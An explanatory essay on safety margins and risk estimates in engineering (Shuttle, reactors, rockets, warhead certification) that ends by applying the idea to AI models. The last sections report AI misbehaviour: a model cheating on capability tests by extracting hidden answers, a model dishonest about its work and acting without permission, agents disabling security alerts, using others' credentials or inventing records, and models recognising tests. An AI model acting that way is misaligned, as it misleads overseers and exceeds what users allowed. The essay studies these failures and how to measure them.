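In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Benjamin and colleagues call the first modern, detailed, full-scope probabilistic risk assessment. It estimated that a US commercial reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per year of operation. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents that melted a core, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

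Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk. The accident at Three Mile Island got worse mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, which the study had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, the operators made the kind of errors that risk analysts did not yet model. Counting only Fukushima gives a rate of one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's prediction.

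This gives some support to the idea that PRAs get the listed risks roughly right, but one accident is very little evidence for a rate. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk too, which would leave no accidents from known risks. If the study's figure had been right for reactors everywhere, the chance of three or more accidents by 2012 would have been about 4%. The figure was therefore probably too low, though nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

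The factor of four also depends on which events one counts. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as one accident because a single event started it, but they note that it involved three meltdowns. Counting each meltdown would raise the rate to about 1 in 3,000. However, the study was about US reactors, and only Three Mile Island was in the United States. Chernobyl's reactor was of a very different Soviet design. Benjamin and colleagues also suggest a factor of ten for the early years, since two accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years, but picking a period because it contains two accidents is likely to make the rate look too high.

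### Handbook failure rates

A PRA needs failure rates for parts, and a new design has no record to supply them. For electronics, many engineers have taken them from MIL-HDBK-217, a US military handbook dating from the 1960s. Its 1965 edition used a single rate for every integrated circuit, 0.4 failures per million hours. Later editions started with a base rate for each type of part and multiplied it by adjustment factors. For one common type of transistor the formula is

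$$\lambda_p = \lambda_b\,\pi_T\,\pi_R\,\pi_S\,\pi_Q\,\pi_E$$

where $\lambda_b$ is the base rate and the other terms adjust it for temperature, power rating, voltage stress, quality and environment.

*Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015) objects that the handbook's formulas give a constant failure rate, which leaves out early-life failures and wear-out, such as solder joints cracking after repeated heating and cooling. The environment factor covers broad settings such as mobile equipment on the ground, without separate values for vibration or humidity. The formulas also gave badly wrong predictions outside the range of the data behind them. When the model for a small memory chip was extended to one with 16 times the capacity, it predicted a failure every 13 seconds.

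A larger problem is that parts cause only some failures. Peter and colleagues cite two surveys from the 1990s in which parts accounted for 22% and 16% of failures in electronic systems. Much of the rest came from design, manufacturing, software and management. If parts cause 22% of a system's failures, even a perfect forecast of part failures would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of 4.5. In 1990 a supporter of the handbook conceded that in general it "does not do a very good job in an absolute sense" of predicting reliability in the field.

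Peter and colleagues favour a rival approach called physics of failure, in which engineers model the processes that break each part, so they are not neutral. They acknowledge this approach also has trouble combining many failure modes into a forecast for a complex system. But few people defend the handbook as a forecasting tool. The Department of Defense last revised it in 1995, and engineers were still using it almost two decades later.

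Rocket makers have underestimated how often their rockets fail. Guarro (2018), in *Launch Vehicle Reliability and Risk Metrics*, explains that US makers took most of their failure rates from handbooks and software based on cars and other ground equipment. They typically estimated the chance of losing a rocket at between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200. In a database of 597 launches since 1981, 37 failed, or about 1 in 16. For one rocket, now retired, the makers' method gave a 1 in 400 chance of failure, but about 1 in 20 of its launches failed.

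Nearly all of the 37 failures came from mistakes in design or production. None came from the random breakdown of a sound part, the only kind of failure these estimates included. US government buyers have since changed their main reliability requirement to cover design and production mistakes as well.

### Estimating the mistakes

Guarro proposes that assessors estimate the chance that somebody makes a critical mistake and multiply it by the chance that the mistake escapes every later check. Suppose the designers of the pump's controller make 20 mistakes that could each stop the pump, and the design then goes through three checks that each catch 80% of mistakes. Each mistake has a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, chance of getting past all three checks, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 15%.

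For a new design, the manufacturer can get these figures before the pump runs by recording how many mistakes each check finds. But the calculation treats the checks as independent, which they may not be. If all three checks miss the same 20% of mistakes, four of the 20 will reach the customer. On Ariane 5, the makers left the real trajectory out of both the specification and the tests, so one check could not make up for another.

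*A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* (Williams, Ross and Nieberding, 2018) looks for mistakes at the level of the whole project. It scores 21 past failures for root causes such as poor testing, rushed schedules and bad communication. An expert scores a new project the same way, and the method converts the score into a probability of failure.

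Williams and colleagues tried the method on the Centaur upper stage that flew on the Titan IV rocket. The predicted failure rate was 4.46%, and the actual rate was 6.67%. The closeness of these figures is limited evidence that the method works, because the method cannot give a figure above 5.85%, the failure rate in the whole set of cases, and the stage flew only 16 times. The method also pointed to the wrong problems, since the project's scores for individual causes were nearly the reverse of those for the actual failure. They attribute this to changes in leadership and manufacturer over 15 years.

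### Weighing the multiplier

Benjamin and colleagues' margin is easier to apply than either of these methods, since it needs only a PRA and a judgement about the project. But they built their table after the fact from a handful of programmes, and they don't report testing it on any others. The table also doesn't match all the cases it was built from. They found no hidden risk in Delta at first, which implies a margin of 0, yet they use Delta to justify a margin of about 1. They may have rounded up for caution.

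Benjamin and colleagues find some support in other kinds of equipment. In Duane's data, some hydromechanical devices began with up to 12 times the risk they had when mature, and some US Army systems began with up to six times. Benjamin and colleagues assume that better technology accounts for a factor of two in each case, as they had estimated for the Shuttle, and that hidden risk accounts for the rest. The remaining ratios of 6 and 3 are in the same range as the Shuttle's, but they depend on that assumption.

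The multiplier also has to be applied to a sound PRA. Benjamin and colleagues restrict it to cases where the known risk is consistent with full PRAs of similar systems that have a long operating record. Even the largest multiplier in the table, 10, would not have raised the rocket makers' handbook estimates of 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000 to the actual failure rate of 1 in 16. That would have taken multipliers of about 12 and 125.

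The multiplier also lowers the estimate of hidden risk whenever the calculated risk falls, even if the hidden faults remain. Suppose the waterworks improves the seal until the calculated risk falls from 1 in 300 to 1 in 500. With a margin of 4, the estimated total falls from 1 in 60 to 1 in 100, and the pumps now pass. But a better seal doesn't fix the controller's cut-off or any other hidden fault. If the hidden risk stays at 1 in 75, the true total is 1 in 65.

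Benjamin and colleagues justify the multiplier by pointing out that many safety measures help with more than the hazard that prompted them. After the Columbia accident, NASA began to photograph the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for damage from foam, and the photographs also helped reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues concede that the reasoning fails for a narrow fix such as the change to the seal. An assessor could therefore keep the hidden risk at its original value unless the designers can explain how a change would reduce it.

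They reply that using no multiplier is also a choice, because it means assuming that hidden risks are small compared with the known ones. The Shuttle, the reactors and the rockets all give reason to doubt that assumption for a new and complex system. Engineers also routinely add reserves for cost, schedule and mass without knowing exactly what they will need them for. This is a good argument for having a margin, but not for any particular size of margin. An assessor who is unsure which to use could report a range. With margins from 1 to 9, the waterworks' estimate of 1 in 300 becomes a range from 1 in 150 to 1 in 30.

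NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel took a similar view in its 2014 report on the Space Launch System and Orion, the rocket and crew capsule for the Artemis Moon programme. It warned that the actual risk, especially on early flights, could be "significantly higher than the calculated or 'advertised' risk", and called for a healthy margin below the highest acceptable level. It also noted that NASA's own safety handbook already told programmes to keep such a margin. The panel drew partly on earlier work by Benjamin and colleagues, so its warning does not independently support their method.

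## Certifying nuclear warheads without a nuclear test

NASA could eventually compare its risk estimates for the Shuttle with the record of 135 flights. The three US nuclear weapons laboratories cannot check their estimates this way, because the country has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992. They still have to tell the government every year whether its warheads would work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, also expects to certify a new warhead, the W93, without another nuclear test (NNSA, 2023). This is probably the strongest official claim that engineers can judge a new design's margins without testing the whole system.

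According to GAO, Congress's auditor, the laboratories began developing a common method for such judgements in 2001, called the quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), and NNSA adopted it as its principal method. Much of its use is secret, but two outside reviews are public. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues reviewed the method for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (2005). A National Research Council committee reviewed it at Congress's request in the National Academies' *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009). Five people worked on both reviews, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

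### Dividing the margin by the uncertainty

The method suits systems that work in stages, where each stage must deliver enough to start the next. Eardley and colleagues use the example of a petrol engine. The spark ignites the fuel only if its energy is above a certain threshold, and extra energy makes almost no difference. They call such a stage a gate, and the steep drop in performance near the threshold a cliff.

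Engineers apply the method in four steps:

1. They list the gates and choose the quantity that has to stay within limits at each one.
2. They estimate the value that the design will deliver and the threshold it has to exceed. The difference is the margin, $M$.
3. They estimate how far each of these two figures could be wrong in the unfavourable direction. The sum is the uncertainty, $U$.
4. They divide $M$ by $U$ and look for a result comfortably above 1.

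The motor of the larger pump has a gate of this kind, since it either gets the heavy impeller turning or stalls. Suppose the engineers estimate that the motor delivers 500 newton-metres of torque, or twisting force, and that the impeller needs 380. Low mains voltage could take 30 from the motor, and a stiff seal could add 20 to what the impeller needs. Then

$$\frac{M}{U} = \frac{500-380}{30+20} = \frac{120}{50} = 2.4$$

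If the motor delivers as little as 470 and the impeller needs as much as 400, the pump still starts. Any ratio above 1 means the lowest credible delivery exceeds the highest credible threshold.

But suppose the engineers took the figure of 20 from a computer model of a clean pump, and grit settling around the impeller overnight can add 100 to what the impeller needs. The true uncertainty is then 130 and the true ratio is 0.92. In the worst case, the impeller needs 480, the motor delivers 470, and the pump stalls. Overlooking a source of uncertainty makes $U$ smaller and the ratio larger, so the team that knows least about its design may report the highest ratio.

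Even a correct $U$ is hard to interpret unless the engineers specify what kind of limit it is. In the table, the ratio stays at 2.4 and only the meaning of the 50 changes.

| Meaning of U | Chance that the motor stalls |
|---|---|
| A limit that the error never exceeds | None |
| Two standard deviations of a normal distribution | About 1 in 1.3 million |
| One standard deviation of a normal distribution | About 1 in 120 |
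| The half-width of a Lorentzian, a bell-shaped curve with long tails | About 1 in 8 |

In the third row, $M/U$ is the same as the reliability index. The committee found that the laboratories had not agreed whether $U$ stood for one standard deviation or two. The laboratories tried to make $U$ cover the whole range of possible error, but knew they might not have succeeded, so they wanted $M/U$ to be well above 1.

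The two reviews also define $M$ differently. Eardley and colleagues subtract $U$ from the margin, so their ratio $M/U$ is 1 lower than the committee's, and the pump's 2.4 becomes 1.4. They calculate that a ratio of 2 on their definition, or 3 on the committee's, gives more than 99.8% assurance if $U$ is one standard deviation of a normal distribution. They consider this more assurance than a weapon needs.

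### Where U comes from

A manufacturer can often measure uncertainty by testing many copies of a part, and the laboratories can usually do this for a warhead's non-nuclear parts. They also fly representative warheads without nuclear material on real missiles, which NNSA's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* calls one of the most important sources of data. For the nuclear parts, Eardley and colleagues found too few data to calculate this uncertainty, so the laboratories estimate it from computer simulations and expert judgement. The old nuclear tests mostly measured overall results, and few covered any one function of a given weapon type. Eardley and colleagues thought even new tests could not supply enough data for statistics.

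The committee's chapter *Use of the QMU Methodology* criticises the laboratories for concentrating on how much their simulation results change when the input data change. This leaves out errors in the simulation itself, such as physical effects that it omits or represents crudely, and equations that computers can solve only approximately. Scientists also adjust some of the simulation's parameters to match past tests, and a good match can hide errors that offset each other.

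For a new design, the committee also saw no clear way to calculate how wrong a simulation might be about an experiment that nobody has done, even if the simulation matches every past experiment. The error depends on how similar the new case is to the old ones, which experts have to judge.

The committee also wanted the laboratories to separate variation between devices from lack of knowledge that affects them all. A standby pump helps if some motors are weaker than others, as it does with manufacturing defects, but if the engineers have underestimated the torque that every impeller needs, the standby will stall too. A single ratio of $M$ to $U$ does not distinguish these cases.

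By 2007 the laboratories had only begun to use the method. According to the chapter *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, their assessment that year explicitly applied it to only one performance measure for each warhead. Before that, they had based their uncertainty ranges mainly on expert judgement.

Both reviews still supported the method, partly because it makes the laboratories quantify uncertainty and shows them where to spend money. Eardley and colleagues saw it work in one case. Most of the ratios they heard about were between 2 and 10, but one component had an unsatisfactory ratio. The laboratory changed the design, which greatly improved that ratio but slightly reduced another.

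### How often the experts were surprised

Because so much of $U$ depends on expert judgement, Eardley and colleagues proposed measuring how good the experts are by counting the US nuclear tests whose results had surprised the people who planned them. From informal conversations at the laboratories, they put the number at about 24 out of nearly 1,200, or 2%. (The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* counts 1,054 explosive tests, which would make the rate 2.3%.) They thought the same measure might give as much as 10% for space launches.

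A surprise rate of 2% would be a very good record, but nobody had checked the files, and the estimate came from the laboratories whose competence was in question. Eardley and colleagues suggested that an outside historian do a proper count. They also argued that 2% probably overstates the risk of human error in today's warheads, because scientists have tested and analysed them more carefully than earlier ones. That argument doesn't apply to a new warhead design that has never been exploded.

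The experts behind the 2% could also learn from one test before planning the next. Eardley and colleagues worried about what would happen when these experts retired without passing on all they knew. A designer who was 30 at the time of the last test would be 64 in 2026.

A ratio cannot account for a gate that is missing from the list. Eardley and colleagues acknowledged that the laboratories could have missed a failure mode, but warned against letting "unknown unknowns" stall the work. They believed that designers already understood nearly everything about how the weapons work, at least qualitatively. This is plausible for designs that the laboratories had tested repeatedly, but less reassuring for a design with new features.

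### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

In 2004 the United States launched a programme to design a replacement warhead that would be safer, easier to maintain and able to enter service without a nuclear test. Cold War designers had kept warheads small and light, which left thin margins. The new warhead could be heavier. Supporters argued that the laboratories could certify it without a test because it would have larger margins and stay close to designs that had already worked.

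In March 2007, NNSA chose a design from the Livermore laboratory over one from Los Alamos. Hafemeister, writing in an American Physical Society newsletter, described the Livermore design as more cautious and previously tested. The Los Alamos design was more creative and had never had a nuclear test. According to the committee's chapter *QMU and the RRW Program*, though, Livermore's designers started from tested designs and then changed them to increase the margins.

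Such changes can lower the ratio $M/U$ instead of raising it, because they may increase $U$ as well as $M$. Suppose the pump manufacturer fits a larger motor that should deliver 600 newton-metres, which raises the margin from 120 to 220. If the uncertainty doubles to 100 because nobody has tested this motor with this impeller, the ratio falls from 2.4 to 2.2.

JASON reviewed the certification plan in 2007 and concluded that "certification is not yet assured", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. According to the extract in Arms Control Wonk's *JASON Questions RRW* (2007), the plan needed new experiments, better computing tools and a better understanding of how their results related to the old nuclear tests. NNSA described the same review more favourably. In *Independent Scientific Review Confirms Technical Approach to RRW*, the agency's head said the panel felt "that we are on the right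 track". The two accounts are compatible if JASON thought that certification might be possible but that nobody had yet shown it to be.

Opponents cited the lack of precedent, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons* says the United States has never certified and deployed a new warhead design without first exploding it in full-scale tests. The committee had a partial counterexample in the Hiroshima bomb, which the military used untested. But designers at the time could predict the force of an explosion only to within a factor of two, which would be unacceptable today. The bomb is therefore much stronger evidence that an untested design can work than that anyone can certify one to modern standards.

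The National Academies concluded in 2009 that the laboratories could, in principle, certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if it was sufficiently "close" to tested designs. The committee wanted ratios above about 3, experiments to fill any gaps in knowledge, and stronger review by people outside the project. It much preferred designs that lie between two tested ones to designs that go beyond them. However, the laboratories had no agreed measure of closeness, and the committee could not offer one. It also found the plan for non-nuclear experiments too limited, because it assumed success and left little room to investigate an unexpected result.

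By then the programme had stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel says new nuclear warheads need more work* reports that the House of Representatives voted in June 2007 to remove all the programme's funding. Work on the design ended the following January, so the laboratories never had to decide whether the warhead was close enough.

### The W93 and the order to resume testing

NNSA now makes a similar argument for the W93, which will go on submarine missiles. Defense Daily's *W93/Mk7 Enters Engineering and Manufacturing Development Phase* calls it the first new US warhead programme in nearly four decades. NNSA says the warhead's key nuclear components will all draw on designs that are in service or that the US has already tested. The warhead will also include modern technology to make it safer, more secure and easier to manufacture.

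NNSA made this claim while it was still comparing possible designs, so it is partly a rule for the designers, who have to reject anything they could not certify without a test. Seapower's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026) reports that the programme has since moved into engineering and manufacturing development. Engineers have also flown the warhead's casing on a research rocket to measure the aerodynamic load, according to Zerkalo.az's *США провели испытания корпуса новой термоядерной боеголовки W93*, which puts the start of production in the mid-2030s. The flight helps certify the non-nuclear parts, but the case for the nuclear parts still depends on past nuclear tests.

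Meanwhile the government has been discussing whether to resume testing. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, does the testing, and that later statements by senior officials did not clarify whether Trump meant explosions. In March 2026 a State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the government had made no decision and did not rule out underground explosions. According to the Straits Times report *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*, he accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny, and said this put the United States at a disadvantage.

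Officials responsible for the weapons still say they see no technical need for a test. Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to lead the US nuclear forces, endorsed the latest finding that the arsenal is safe and reliable, according to myportal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. In May, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told senators that the laboratory heads had again certified the arsenal, but that the president might have "other reasons" for a test, as TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing* reports. Not everyone accepts the technical judgement, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads* describes an older argument that only testing can make the country sure its weapons work.

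These officials are not neutral, since a government that relies on its weapons to deter others has a strong reason to sound confident in them. Their yearly finding also concerns existing warheads, whose designs the country tested in nuclear explosions before 1992. It is evidence that the laboratories can maintain ageing copies of tested designs, which is easier than certifying a new design.

### Staying close to the archive

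The case for certifying the W93 without a nuclear test depends on the archive of past tests at almost every step. Scientists use the archive to adjust their simulations, to find where performance would drop sharply, and to decide whether a new design is close enough to an old one. The archive's value also affects the debate about resuming tests. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would give those countries a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge.

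A country or company without such an archive could do the same arithmetic, but it would have much less reason to trust its figure for $U$. The pump manufacturer has a long record for one smaller model, and the new pump moves twice as much water. That record can support claims about parts carried over from the smaller model that work under the same conditions, but the manufacturer has never run a pump this large. If it had already tested both smaller and larger models until they failed, its engineers could estimate the new pump's thresholds by interpolating between those failures.

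## Whether a learned system has a design margin

The manufacturer can give the pump's casing a margin of 10 bar because its engineers know four things about it:

- its function, which is to hold water;
- its conditions of use, with pressures of up to 20 bar;
- a quantity that measures how far it is from failing, here the pressure;
- a model that links the design to that quantity, such as a formula for the bursting pressure of a wall of given thickness.

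Suppose the waterworks also wants an AI agent (a language model that can operate software by itself) to run the pumps, order parts and answer customers. The agent's developer would struggle to supply any of the four.

### Specifying what an agent should do

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, was at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. His colleagues there built missile guidance systems and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026) describes their methods. They knew exactly what a device had to do and in what environment. Their models ranged from the tolerances of single components to the performance of the whole device, and firmly predicted that it would work. They designed tests to produce many measurements instead of a pass or a fail,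 because a mismatch with the models could reveal something the models had left out. Normally nobody relied on a device until realistic full-scale tests had also matched the predictions, though the Probe's instrument worked without a trial run near the Sun.

Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the abilities of a very capable person. He imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist. The AGI's owners would want it to do things that nobody had thought of, which would make it both valuable and impossible to specify.

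Joshua Achiam of OpenAI takes the opposite view in two Twitter posts that Byrnes quotes. In 2021 he called it a very dumb mistake to reject the safety practices of other engineering fields wholesale. In 2022 he wanted researchers to "actually write a damn specification", with hundreds of pages covering specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of use. AI companies have since done some of this. One reader of Byrnes's post comments that much of the safety work on current chatbots consists of writing a huge specification for situations such as a request for medical advice. The town could write a fair part of such a specification for its agent, including limits on water pressure and on what the agent may spend without approval.

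Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to engineer an AI to obey even a specification that only says what it must not do, such as break the law. An AGI that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is, while for one that follows the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages.

A list of prohibitions is more useful to an assessor than Byrnes allows, because a margin exists only for a stated way of failing, and each prohibition describes one. The town can count how often its agent overspends, but would find it hard to count "bad things". Byrnes is right, though, that writing a rule down does not make a system follow it.

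The count still gives a failure rate only for the test conditions. Another reader suggested aiming for 99.99% success on narrow tasks, and Byrnes replied that this might well be possible. He compared it to making a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but might be 10% reliable at speed in cold rain. Byrnes thinks people can extrapolate across such a change in conditions between testing and use, called a distribution shift, only if they deeply understand the system.

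### The distance to a classifier's boundary

Image classifiers come closest to having a margin in the engineer's sense. Suppose the waterworks points a camera at its intake screen and trains a classifier to label each picture "clear" or "blocked". Each picture is a list of brightness values, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. The decision boundary separates the points labelled "clear" from those labelled "blocked". The distance from a picture to the boundary is the size of the smallest change that would alter its label. A certified radius is a distance within which a proof guarantees that the label stays the same.

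Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published a widely used proof in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The tester adds random noise to many copies of the picture, has the classifier label each copy, and takes the most common label as the answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the most common label comes up with a probability of at least $p$, which must be above one half, the answer cannot change within a radius of

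$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the average below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 99%, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. The tester has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so the limits on failure-free testing apply too. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can claim with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is above 99.993%, which gives a radius of 1.9 with the same $\sigma$.

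ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Cohen and colleagues' classifier correctly labelled 49% of its test pictures with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by removing the noise with an image-generating model before classifying each copy. But 0.5 is a very small distance. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one white pixel black changes its red, green and blue values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.7. Nobody has proved that the classifier would still be right after such a change, though it very probably would be, since the true distance to the boundary can be much larger than the certified radius.

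The certificate covers the failure mode in which a small change to a picture flips its label. It doesn't show that the original label was right. It also doesn't cover large changes, such as mud on the lens or an unfamiliar kind of debris, which alter a picture by far more than 0.5.

For a language model, it is not even clear what to measure. "Open the valve" and "Do not open the valve" differ by two words and should have opposite effects, while two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing. Byrnes notes that, after years of work, nobody has made a language model that users cannot trick into ignoring its rules.

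### The gap below a danger threshold

AI companies' safety frameworks use a different kind of margin, the gap between what a model can do and the point at which its abilities become dangerous. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes, and needs safeguards during development as well. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by a non-profit that tests AI models, companies typically check for dangerous abilities during training, before release and after release. As long as a model is measurably below a threshold, the company has time to prepare.

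This margin depends on how well anyone can measure a model's ability. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model succeeds on in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts.

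| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

All three ways of treating cheating attempts are defensible, but each has drawbacks. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, though finding a hidden answer is also a skill, and one relevant to a cybersecurity threshold. Excluding the attempts removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

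A margin is useful only if it is larger than its uncertainty, as in the certification of warheads. The highest estimate for Sol is at least 24 times the lowest. A company that relied on the usual figure of 11.3 hours would need a danger threshold above 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, to be sure that the model was below it under every scoring method. To cover the top of the interval in the middle row, the threshold would have to exceed 11,400 hours, or more than five working years. METR could not check a margin below either threshold with tasks that take a person a day at most, just as a test rig that reaches only 20 bar can't show at what pressure a casing will burst.

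METR still concluded that Sol had not reached the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. The judgement is reasonable, but it is an expert inference rather than a measured margin.

Assessors disagreed in a similar way about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, compares the biology results in OpenAI's report. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for the High threshold and slightly better on those for the Critical threshold. One outside assessor found large improvements, and another found mixed results. OpenAI rated the model High in biology, but how far it is from Critical seems to depend on whose tests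 one believes.

That same month, OpenAI proposed basing common industry limits on a different measure, perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

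Using perplexity avoids having to decide how to score cheating. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures. Calculating a margin requires a danger point as well as a measurement, and it is hard to see how anyone could work out the perplexity at which a model becomes able to design a pathogen.

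Capability thresholds cover the risk that a model becomes dangerous before its developer has safeguards ready, but not the risk that it misuses the abilities it already has. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A model could do both while far below every capability threshold.

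### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case can combine behaviour and ability in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument can include numerical claims, for instance that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 attempts by an agent to break out of its test environment. If researchers stage 300 attempts and the monitor catches every one, they can make this claim with 95% confidence, provided real attempts resemble the staged ones.

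On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

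The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. Developers would check their training tasks for ways to earn rewards by cheating. They would also attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments where models run) to find gaps. A live monitor would automatically pause a run if an agent misbehaved. Developers would also track how often models detect that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

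The September guidelines address harm during reinforcement learning and do not extend to a model's use inside or outside the company. Outside assessors will examine part of the argument. As Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the firm Apollo Research is assessing four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
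2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it in internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

All four could be true of a model that does harm by mistake. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as also covering monitoring notifications.

Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but would still be inadequate for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the habit of listing risks, which is also the weakness of probabilistic risk assessments.

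### Why the failures are hard to list

Engineers can list many of a pump's failure modes by asking what would happen if each part stopped serving its purpose, for example if the seal stopped sealing or the bearing stopped turning. They can't use this method on a language model, which consists of billions of numbers that training has adjusted. No designer gave any of these numbers a purpose, and a single one can affect many unrelated behaviours.

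A model's behaviour also depends on everything it has read and done so far in a task. OpenAI accepts that nobody can test a model in every possible environment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when OpenAI staff began limited use of a model trained for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. This is ordinary reliability growth, and the new tests came only after the failures had happened.

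OpenAI also has AI agents search for failures by changing a model's task and surroundings and watching how it responds. The agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. This kind of search can find failures before customers do, but it can't show that none remain.

Tests of learned systems are also weaker because a language model, unlike a pump on a test bench, may recognise a test and behave differently. Researchers at OpenAI write that this has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and cite work on two models from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to the OpenAI report that Mowshowitz quotes.

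Suppose an agent passes 3,000 tests without a failure, which would normally support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If it recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and they support a rate below 1 in 100. The assessor also has to know what share of the tests the agent recognises, which is difficult if the agent can recognise a test without mentioning it.

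A model that recognizes a test can look worse in it than it is in real use. In a recent study, OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in use. A test like this may therefore show which of two models is safer without showing how often either will fail.

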